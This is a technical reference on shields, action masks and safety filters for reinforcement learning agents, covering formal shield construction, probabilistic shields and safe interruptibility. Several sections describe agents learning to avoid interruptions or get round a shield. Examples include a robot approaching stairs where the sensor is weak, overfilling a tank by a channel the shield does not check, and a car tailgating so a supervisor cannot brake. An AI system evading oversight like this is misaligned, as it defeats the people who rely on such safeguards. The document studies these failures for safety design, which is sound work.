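# Shields and action masks as selective interruption of reinforcement learning agents

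## What it means to block single actions of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. When the agent controls a robot or a car, some errors are too harmful to allow even once. Engineers therefore add a shield, a component outside the agent that checks actions against a safety requirement and prevents those that violate it. A common form is the action mask, which removes certain actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Both are called selective interruption because they block only one action, or one kind of action, while the agent keeps running.

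### The learning loop

Take a delivery robot in an office building. At each time step it observes a state (its position and speed, the parcel's destination), chooses an action (forward, left, right, wait) and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

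R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. A parcel that arrives after five steps adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to the return, and one that arrives after ten steps adds about 3.5. Now suppose a wheeled robot at the top of a stairwell has to deliver a parcel one floor down. The lift takes ten steps, and going over the edge takes five. If the designer forgot to subtract anything for a smashed robot or an injured passer-by, going over the edge gives the higher return, which is the only measure the learner has for comparing the two routes.

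Many learners keep a running estimate of each action's value, which is the return expected from taking it in a given state. An on-policy learner estimates this from the choices its current policy makes, including random experiments. An off-policy learner can use any recorded choices, such as its own old ones or another agent's, to estimate how well a different policy would do. Sarsa is the textbook example of an on-policy algorithm, and Q-learning of an off-policy one. Suppose the robot moves from the corridor to the landing. Both algorithms update the value of that move with the reward just received plus γ times a value for the landing. Q-learning uses the value of the best action on the landing, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually took there, so a poor random turn lowers the value it gives the move. Among neural-network methods, *Reinforcement learning for control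 of partial differential equations* (2026) classes PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as on-policy, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) as off-policy.

The distinction matters here because a block makes the robot do things its policy did not choose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the block does not by itself determine how the learner will respond.

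### Stopping the agent or stopping an action

The older picture of interruption is a big red button that shuts the agent down. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside. The human only meant to protect the robot from rain, but the shutdowns became part of the task it was learning.

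Their formal scheme also covers gentler measures. When an interruption starts, a separate interruption policy takes over from the agent's own, and it may halt all motion or just move the robot back from a cliff. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) set a narrower goal of interfering with the agent only when safety requires it.

In practice, blocking a single action differs from shutting the agent down mostly in how much it disrupts and how often it happens. Shutting down the delivery robot also stops the safe part of its work, so people do it rarely. Blocking one action disrupts little and can happen thousands of times during training, and each block can leave a trace in the data the agent learns from.

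### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 47 works and sorted their methods into three groups by what each method does to the action. To illustrate all three, suppose the robot at the stairwell is on the landing and its policy gives forward (over the edge) a probability of 0.6, left (towards the lift) 0.2, right 0.1 and wait 0.1.

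Masking rules out an action before the agent chooses. The mask sets the probability of forward to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one, which gives left 0.5, right 0.25 and wait 0.25. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains that programmers usually do this in a neural network by replacing the network's raw score for the action with a huge negative number, such as minus 100 million, before converting the scores to probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield that works this way preemptive. The agent receives the list of permitted actions together with the state and picks from that list, so the proposed action (what the policy chose) and the executed action (what reached the environment) are always the same. However, the shield must check every action in every state, and the learning algorithm must accept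 a mask.

Action replacement happens after the agent has chosen. The robot proposes moving forward, the shield checks only that proposal, and the robot executes a fixed safe action, such as waiting, instead. Over many visits to the landing, it now waits with probability 0.7 and turns left with probability 0.2, because replacement shifts all the forbidden probability to waiting, whereas the mask spread it proportionally over the other actions. The substitute can also vary. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, also allow the least risky action or the safe action with the highest estimated value, and Krasowski and colleagues include a random draw from the safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues, who call a shield that acts after the agent's choice "post-posed", let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

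Projection also acts after the choice. When the agent proposes an action a, the shield executes the action â that minimises the distance dist(a, â) among all actions that pass the safety check. Control engineers call such a device a safety filter. Projection suits actions that are numbers, such as a robot's speed, because a choice between left, right and wait may have no sensible notion of "nearest". If the robot proposes 1 metre per second near the edge, where anything above 0.3 is unsafe, the shield executes 0.3. It turns every proposal above 0.3 into exactly 0.3, so the learner gets a lot of experience at the boundary of the safe set and comparatively little in its interior, as Krasowski and colleagues point out.

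After replacement or projection there are two actions on the table, and the designer has to decide which one enters the training data. Suppose the robot proposed forward and the shield made it wait. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records:

- the naive record, which pairs the proposal with what followed it (forward, no reward, still on the landing);
- the safe-action record, which pairs the executed action with what followed (wait, no reward, still on the landing);
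- the penalty record, which is the naive record with a deduction from the reward for having proposed something unsafe;
- both the safe-action record and the penalty record.

The choice of record determines what the robot can learn about the stairs. From the naive record, it learns that moving forward at the edge is as harmless as waiting, which is true as long as the shield is there. From the safe-action record, it correctly learns what waiting does but learns nothing about moving forward. The safe-action record also trains the policy on an action it did not choose. Off-policy methods are designed to handle this but on-policy methods are not, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend this record only for off-policy methods. The penalty record is the only one of the three single records that marks the proposed action as a mistake.

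Alshiekh and colleagues note that a learning agent can work behind a post-posed shield without any information that the shield exists.

### When the block is present

A block can be present during training, during deployment (the period of real use after training), or during both.

Blocking actions only during training makes sense where supervision is expensive or temporary. Langlois and Everitt describe a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road while it learns but will not be there afterwards. For the delivery robot, the supervisor would be an attendant who walks beside it for the first month. The policy should not depend on the attendant, because no one will be there to keep the robot off the stairs in the second month.

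Blocking actions only at deployment is a way to make an existing policy safer. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for doing so: the real world differs from the simulator in which the robot trained, and the training may have imposed no hard safety limits. A post-posed shield suits this use well because it works on a fixed policy and requires no changes to the learner. But the policy was trained without the shield, so it hasn't learned what to do when an action is blocked. If a robot trained in simulation always chooses forward on the landing, and the shield always substitutes waiting, the robot will stay there until someone moves it. The paper warns of a milder version of this problem, a loss of performance when the shield forces safe but inferior actions.

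In the shielding literature, a shield usually blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. During training, it prevents accidents while the policy is still poor. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it must also stay on afterwards, because even a learner punished for every unsafe action it proposes may end up with unsafe actions in its final policy.

### Invalid actions and harmful actions

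Much of the evidence on masks comes from games, where the masked actions are mostly invalid rather than dangerous. Huang and Ontañón's examples are walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold, which the game simply discards. Masks are popular in this setting because there are so many invalid actions. The full action list of the video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries. In the small strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used for their experiments, a learner without a mask spends nearly all its time on orders that do nothing. Usually two units can take an order, so a randomly chosen map cell contains one of them with probability 0.125 on a 4 × 4 map and 0.0034 on a 24 × 24 map.

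Leaving invalid actions available wastes time and can also impair learning. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that a network that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid can also come to avoid it in unvisited states where it is valid, because the network uses the same internal features in both cases. This is a problem of learning efficiency, and a mask is a good remedy for it.

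Unlike an invalid move in a game, driving over the edge of a stairwell is possible, does damage, and in the example above earns reward. If someone removes a mask on invalid actions, the rules of the game still stop them and the worst outcome is a wasted turn, but nothing else stops the agent from driving over the edge if the mask on the stairs is removed. Masking invalid actions also takes no reward from the learner, because they never earn any, whereas blocking a rewarding shortcut lowers the learner's return every time. Pressure to get round a block can be expected only in the second case, so experiments on invalid actions are weak evidence for or against it.

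The designer also knows different things about invalid and harmful actions. A game's rules specify which actions are invalid, but determining whether an action is harmful usually requires predicting its consequences. Krasowski and colleagues observe that Huang and Ontañón assume the set of safe actions is known, which is typical only of games and grid worlds.

### Four tests for a block

A block can "work" in several senses, which this reference separates into four tests. The division is original to this reference, though each part has precedents in the literature.

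1. Does the block catch what it should?
2. Does it leave other behaviour intact?
3. Does it give the agent no reason to avoid it?
4. Does it leave acceptable behaviour when someone lifts it?

Alshiekh and colleagues call the property behind the first question "correctness". It is hard to meet because the shield has to intervene early. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge, while nothing is visibly wrong. The same is true of the delivery robot at full speed with a heavy parcel. A shield that checks only whether the next step leads over the edge will intervene too late for braking to help. When no option is safe enough, the shields of Pranger and Könighofer choose the least unsafe one.

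The second question matches what Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it as the condition that the shielded policy keeps the original policy's choice whenever that choice is in the permitted set. This condition alone is not enough, since the permitted set may be far too small. A mask that forbids all movement within ten metres of the stairwell prevents every fall, but it also ruins the deliveries because the agent can't reach the lift next to the stairs.

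A block can do well on both counts and still give the robot a reason to avoid it. Suppose the shield is precise, but each intervention delays the robot. The robot may learn to stay away from the floor with the stairwell, as the warehouse robot stayed out of the rain, and parcels for that floor go undelivered. Or, if the sensor that triggers the shield works badly in a dim side corridor, the robot may learn to approach the stairs from there. Langlois and Everitt distinguish between an agent steering towards states where the block constrains it less, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, and an agent shaping its policy so that the check does not trigger. A workaround is behaviour that avoids a block or reaches the forbidden outcome by another path.

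The last two questions are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite answers. Suppose the shield replaces forward with the best safe action, a left turn to the lift, and the robot learns from the naive record. Forward and left both end at the lift and earn the same reward, so the robot loses nothing by being blocked and has no reason to avoid the shield. It also has no reason to stop proposing forward. It may keep proposing forward for a year without an accident, then fall on the first day after somebody switches the shield off.

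Orseau and Armstrong say that a safely interruptible agent should learn to behave optimally as if it will never be interrupted again. They state that this is desirable on the assumption that the designer has already written a correct reward function. The delivery robot's reward omits the damage, so a learner that met their standard perfectly would go for the stairs as soon as it could. Penalizing unsafe proposals departs from this standard, because each intervention then lowers the robot's reward. The penalties can teach the robot to keep away from the edge, which helps once the shield is gone, but the robot can also escape them by avoiding the sensor.

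## What proofs guarantee about the shield itself

Proofs about shields mainly concern the first two of the four tests, which are whether the shield blocks what it should and whether it leaves other behaviour intact. Many build on the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, who compute a shield before learning starts, using a written safety requirement and a rough model of the environment.

### From a requirement to a list of allowed actions

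A small water tank can illustrate each step. Its level must stay between 1 and 9 litres. At every time step, the agent sets the inlet valve to "open", which raises the level by 1 or 2 litres, or "close", which lowers it by 0 or 1. The exact change depends on how much water people draw, which the agent can't control.

The designer first writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic, so the tank's requirement is G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9). Alshiekh and colleagues accept only safety requirements, meaning that every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and no later event can undo it. Examples are "The tank never overflows" and "Once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds", although a shield needs a memory to enforce the second.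 "Someone eventually refills the tank" is not a safety requirement, because a refill may still come however long the tank has been empty. A standard procedure turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state at the first violation.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse finite-state model of what the environment can do after each action. It contains no probabilities and leaves out whatever has no bearing on safety. In the tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent has to save heating energy, but the abstraction can omit how energy use depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance. It must include everything the real environment can do to the water level, or the proof does not apply.

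Together, the automaton and the abstraction define a two-player game. In each round, the environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the automaton ever enters its error state. Treating the water users as an opponent prepares for the worst case, and doesn't require believing that they are trying to flood the tank.

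Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. A program can find it by elimination. It starts with all states that are not errors, deletes every state in which each available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states drop out. If W is the winning region, the shield permits the following actions in state s:

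allowed(s) = { a : every possible next state after a lies in W }

A preemptive shield gives this list to the agent, and a post-posed shield checks the agent's proposal against it.

If the valve can switch at every step, the shield must block "open" from level 8 upwards, because opening at 8 may lead to 10. Opening at 7 is safe because it leads only to 8 or 9. The shield must also block "close" at level 1, because closing there may lead to 0. Every level from 1 to 9 still has at least one permitted action, so all nine belong to the winning region.

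Now suppose that each choice binds for two steps, because frequent switching wears out the valve. Opening then adds between 2 and 4 litres, so the shield must block "open" at level 6 and above. To find this by elimination, the game state must include whether the valve is still bound. The state "level 8, bound open" is within the limits, but the program deletes it because the agent can't close the valve before the next step, which leads to 9 or 10. The program also deletes "level 9, bound open" and "level 1, bound closed". Opening at level 6 can lead to "level 8, bound open", so the shield must block it. At level 7, the first step leads to 8 or 9, both legal, but the second may reach 11. A shield that checked only the next step would allow "open" at 6 and 7, and would detect the problem only after the valve was bound.

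| Level | Valve can switch at every step | Each choice binds for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open |
| 2 | open or close | open |
| 3 to 5 | open or close | open or close |
| 6 and 7 | open or close | close |
| 8 and 9 | close | close |

The tank in the original paper holds 100 litres, the inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting stays fixed for three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

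Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct. The run never violates the requirement, because every permitted action leads to another state in the winning region. The agent also always has a permitted action, because a state without one would not be in the winning region. Neither argument depends on the learner, so the guarantee covers an untrained network that acts at random as well as a trained policy.

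### Minimal interference

A shield that permitted only one safe action in each state would also be correct, so Alshiekh and colleagues prove a further property called minimal interference. It means that the shield blocks an action only if no later choice could rule out a violation after that action.

If the shield blocks "open" at some level, the environment can force a violation in the game after that action. In a real environment where everything the abstraction allows happens with some positive probability, opening the valve at that level brings a non-zero chance of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. The designer can't rule out that this is the actual environment, because it fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. Any correct shield built on the same abstraction would therefore have to block the action too.

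A shield's interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the designer of the small tank knows only that an open valve adds between 1 and 3 litres, a shield for the freely switching valve blocks "open" from level 7 instead of level 8. The block at 7 is unnecessary because the level in the real tank never rises by more than 2 litres at a time, but the shield still meets the proof's definition of minimal interference. Unnecessary blocking can be a serious problem in large environments, where an exact model is too big to analyse. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) warn in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* that the coarse abstractions used there can make a shield so restrictive that the learner fails to find its best policy.

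The proof also requires the shield to block any action with a non-zero chance of causing a violation. If the tank rose by 2 litres only once in a million openings, the shield would still block "open" at level 8. If every action carries some small chance of a violation, the winning region is empty and no shield of this kind exists.

### Shields that permit some risk

A probabilistic shield uses a model that includes probabilities and blocks an action only if the risk exceeds a threshold. Designers have to decide what the threshold applies to and how far ahead to look.

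Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, look a fixed number of steps ahead, the horizon k. For each action a they compute v(a), the lowest probability of a violation within the horizon that the agent can still achieve after taking a. If v* is the lowest such value among the available actions, the shield permits a when

δ · v(a) ≤ v*

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The limit is therefore 2% where the safest action carries a 1% risk, and 80% where it carries a 40% risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an available action. The shield can also use an absolute threshold, permitting only actions below a fixed risk and falling back on the safest action where none qualifies.

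Both versions are optimistic because v(a) is computed assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible after a. But at the next decision the shield will again permit actions riskier than the safest one, and the agent may take them. Könighofer and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that computes the risk under the worst later behaviour.

Probabilistic shields use a finite horizon because, over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model's probabilities can add up. However, a finite horizon can miss risk that accumulates slowly. Suppose every step carries an independent risk of 0.001. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so a shield with a horizon of 100 steps and a limit of 10% never blocks anything. Over 1,000 steps, the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

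The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness, and the experiments show how much the horizon matters. It permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ, where h = 100 and θ = 0.05 by default. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken.

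In the crossroads test environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 or more, no episode was unsafe, and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In an aircraft environment, about 8% of episodes were unsafe at every horizon tested, although θ was 5%, because the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule.

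Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit on the risk over the entire run. The agent starts with a violation budget, say 10%. At each step it has to divide the budget among the states that might come next, so that the expected budget after the step is no larger than the budget before it. A state in which the violation has happened uses up a budget of 1. Suppose a shortcut fails with probability 0.04 each time. If b is the budget left after a successful first use, then

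0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × b = 0.10

and b is 0.0625. A second use leaves about 0.023. A third would need at least 0.04, so the shield blocks it. This is the right place to stop, since two uses fail with a probability of 7.8% and three with 11.5%. The agent can still take the shortcut a third time with a probability of up to about 59% if a risk-free route is available for the rest of the run, because the shield limits the probabilities with which the agent chooses and not just the list of actions.

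The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues treats an action the same way whenever the tank and the valve are in the same condition. A shield with a budget may permit an action at one time and later block it in the same state, so the learner has to see the remaining budget to make sense of the blocks.

### Computing the shield while the agent runs

Most shields analyse every action in every state beforehand, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the states and actions. Könighofer and colleagues instead do the analysis while the agent runs, between its decisions. In their example, a service robot drives down a corridor and has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Meanwhile, a program works out which situations the robot might meet there, including all the positions that other robots could have reached by then. It computes the risk of each route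 and blocks the risky ones. If another robot commits to a route before then, the program can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

The program doesn't have to analyse situations that never come up, so it can handle large or changing environments. But its computing time has no upper limit, so the robot may reach a situation before the program has finished analysing it. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the agent can do something harmless, such as waiting, which makes it better suited to a robot in a corridor than to a car on a motorway. The method also needs a model of how the other robots behave, with a probability for each of their choices.

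### Shields that enforce goals as well as limits

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds liveness requirements, meaning that something good must eventually happen. For example, a robot might have to keep returning to its charging station. Blocking single actions enforces this poorly because no single action breaks the requirement, and a robot that drives away from the charger can still come back later.

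Their shield takes a trained policy that gives each action a probability and shifts these probabilities towards actions that make progress on the requirement. An enforcement parameter determines how strongly it does this. An operator can change the parameter during the run, for instance by raising it when the battery is nearly empty. The operator can also add walls or new goals, and the shield adapts to these and to broken actuators. It needs only the graph of the environment (which states can follow which), not the transition probabilities.

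Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough enforcement parameter brings the reward as close as desired to the optimal reward without a shield. The result requires that every state in the winning region can be reached from every other, so it excludes environments with one-way doors. The parameter also determines how often the robot visits its goal, such as a charger. The shield guarantees only that the robot will eventually get there, with no deadline, so a robot that gives up almost no reward may visit the charger very rarely.

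### Shields built on models learned from data

The probabilistic shields described so far take their probabilities from a designer, who in practice often doesn't know them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the guarantee can break if the shield treats the frequencies of outcomes in recorded data as the true probabilities. Instead, they collect samples for each action in each state and compute a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values within these ranges.

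If an action has been harmless in all of 100 trials, the 95% interval for its probability of harm still extends to 3.6%. After 1,000 harmless trials, the upper limit falls to 0.37%. More data therefore makes the shield less cautious, but it never proves that harm is impossible. The method therefore also requires either the graph of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

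Given this, they prove that every policy the shield permits keeps the risk over the entire run below the limit, with the chosen confidence. They also prove that for every safe policy, the shield permits one whose return is nearly as good, with a gap that shrinks as the intervals get narrower. If the shield works on a simplified description of the environment, the second result also requires that the full run can be reconstructed from the shield's observations and the actions taken. Otherwise, two situations that the shield can't distinguish might require different behaviour.

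They tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The interval-based shields met the required safety level throughout. Shields based on plain frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety figures come from 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, a small sample for checking a probability, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the test. The samples must also cover every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is harmless in the simulator they used but not on a real robot.

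*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* addresses that difficulty by learning the probabilities during training, assuming that the designer already knows the graph. The agent explores behind a provisional shield, and every 1,000 episodes the program updates its estimates and computes a new shield. A cautious shield can block an action because little is known about it, which prevents the agent from learning more about that action. To avoid this, the agent's random exploratory actions bypass the shield, leaving about 5% of training steps unprotected.

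The results vary by environment. In one that rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well, 99.2% of episodes ended unsafely without a shield. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities, but its agent earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 under the shield with the true probabilities. Cautious estimates did not always produce safer policies. In the aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early on. Frequent visits narrowed the intervals along that route, so it looked safer than the unexplored alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it.

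### Whether a shield lowers the best attainable return

Alshiekh and colleagues showed that a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments will also converge behind a shield, because an environment with a shield in front of it is just another environment. The learner must be able to see the shield's internal state (whether the valve is still bound, for instance), and the rule for choosing substitute actions must not change over time. The result doesn't establish that the final policy is any good, so it only partly answers the common worry that a shield makes the agent worse at its task. The shield may keep the learner from finding good policies, or the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions and trigger repeated corrections that make the robot jerk back and forth.

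*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained with a perfect safety filter can perform as well as any safe policy. The filter φ turns each proposed action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a). It always outputs a safe action, and it leaves the proposal unchanged if it is already safe. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent within the largest set of states where the agent can avoid failure forever.

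For an agent that trains behind the filter, the best attainable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E V(s′) the expected value of the next state after the filter has acted. As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. The maximum is therefore the same as for an agent that chooses directly among the safe actions. Since the two agents face the same equation, and the equation has only one solution, they can attain the same return. (For continuous actions, the proof uses a supremum in place of the maximum.)

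The proof has several conditions:

- The filter is perfect, so it catches every unsafe action and changes no safe one.
- There are states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty, and every training episode starts in one of them.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm converges in ordinary environments, and whatever it needs for this, such as trying actions often enough, also holds behind the filter.
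- The same filter stays in place at deployment.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing such a filter does not scale beyond six continuous variables. Their simulated car has at least 40, so they used neural approximations, and one type let some violations through. The proof also fails if the filter is too strict. If it forbids all movement within ten metres of the stairwell, φ(s, a) no longer covers all the safe actions and the maximum may fall, so the worry about lost performance is justified for an over-cautious filter.

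The third condition rules out a shield that is still adapting. This matters because, in experiments with the adaptive shield, the reward in several environments dropped after an update and then recovered as the policy adjusted.

The theorem also compares the filtered agent only with other safe agents. Behind a perfect filter, the delivery robot can still earn a return of about 3.5 by using the lift, so the filter reduces its return no more than the safety requirement itself does. But if the robot found a way around the filter, it could earn about 2.4 more by going over the edge.

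The proof also does not show that the policy learns to behave safely by itself. An optimal policy for the small tank may keep proposing "open" at level 8, just as the robot keeps proposing forward, so the last condition is needed.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | What the designer must supply | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Everything the environment can do that affects safety | No violations |
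| Könighofer and colleagues | The probabilities of these events, including other agents' choices | A limit on risk within the horizon, if the agent then acts as safely as possible |
| Anand and colleagues | The graph of possible transitions | Safety and liveness, from states where both are achievable |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples of every action in every state, and either the graph or a minimum probability | A limit on risk over the entire run, with a chosen confidence |
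| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* | The graph of possible transitions | Estimates that improve with data, but no protection during random exploration |
| Oh and colleagues | A perfect filter | No violations, and in the limit the best return of any safe policy |

All of these methods depend on a model, even when the model comes from data or is built into the filter. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a wrong model can remove the protection. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the tank example, they merge all such cases into a single "paradise state" in which the system always wins. Every action is then a winning action, so the shield blocks none of them. An engineer would want a shield that becomes more restrictive when something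 unexpected happens.

The shield must also have correct readings of everything that matters for safety. If the gauge of the small tank shows 5 when the level is 7, the shield permits a two-step opening that may take the level to 11. Experiments often avoid this problem. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the submarine video game Seaquest, the agent saw only the images on the screen. The shield got the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, a source that a real submarine doesn't have.

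Finally, the proofs assume that the agent can affect the environment only through the actions that the shield checks. An engineer can confirm this for a tank with a single valve by looking at the pipes. But suppose the delivery robot looks after the tank and can also pour in water from a bucket. The level could then rise while the valve is closed, which no move in the game represents. The shield would still block "open" at the right levels, but a robot rewarded for a full tank could make it overflow using the bucket.

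## What theory predicts the agent will learn when its actions are changed

The robot that can overfill the tank with a bucket will do so only if it has learned that this increases its reward. Whether it learns this depends partly on how its learning algorithm treats the steps where the shield overrode the policy. Some algorithms learn the same policy they would have learned without a shield. Others learn a policy that triggers the shield less often, either because the robot behaves more safely or because it has found a way around the shield.

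### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions with three quantities. The initiation function I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for instance because the robot is close to a cliff or because someone has pressed a button. The interruption policy π_INT determines what the agent does while interrupted. The number θ is the probability that a call for an interruption takes effect. If the agent's own policy is π, it executes action a with probability

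INT(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Suppose the delivery robot's policy on the landing is to go forward with probability 0.6 and wait with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the landing always calls for an interruption, the interruption policy is to wait, and θ is 0.9. The robot then goes forward with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and waits with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

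An agent that is always stopped in the same situation never finds out what its own choice would have led to, and this can prevent it from learning the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent disregard some interruptions, starting with θ below 1 and raising it towards 1 during training.

They call a policy safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some such schedule for θ makes the learned policy as good, in the long run, as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. They compare the two policies from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The interruptions may bias the agent early on, but the bias has to vanish with time.

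Safe interruptibility in Orseau and Armstrong's sense is narrower than interruptibility in the everyday sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators being able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. A robot whose stop button is in a locked cabinet may meet this definition and still learn to avoid the rooms where people tend to press it. A robot may also be safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense even if its stop button doesn't work.

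An agent that earns as much as possible under interruptions can fail their definition. They prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second state for a reward of 1. The second state also pays 1 per step, but there an interruption can force an action that pays 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the agent should move. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most

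1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.75

even if nothing interrupts the agent after its first step in the second state. Staying now earns more, and an agent that maximises its actual return never goes where people can interrupt it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

An interruption changes how often the agent tries each action, but it doesn't change what follows from an action. Q-learning depends only on what follows, because it values the next state by the best action there, whatever the agent then does. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the environment has finitely many states and actions, every state can be reached from every other, the rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps executing every action in every state.

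Sarsa's update uses the agent's next action, which may be a forced one. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the interrupted policy, and in the two-state example it settles on staying. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. They call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible.

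These results matter only for an agent that keeps learning while people or shields overrule it. If learning stops before the interruptions start, a designer can train the agent undisturbed and add the interruptions to the finished policy.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, has a weaker version of the property that holds on average over time. Nobody could build this agent, because it requires unlimited computation. They present the agent as a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent will inevitably resist being shut down.

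### Several agents learning at once

A guarantee for one agent can fail when several learn together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, unless Bob's car is so close behind that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars and reduces their reward. Bob's car learns to tailgate, despite a small penalty for driving too close, because this keeps Adam from braking.

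When there are several agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues require that the agents keep trying every action in every state, and that interruptions do not affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given action in a given state. They do not compare the result with an optimum, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. Interruptions still make some updates more frequent than others, so if learning could settle in several stable outcomes, interruptions can influence which one it reaches.

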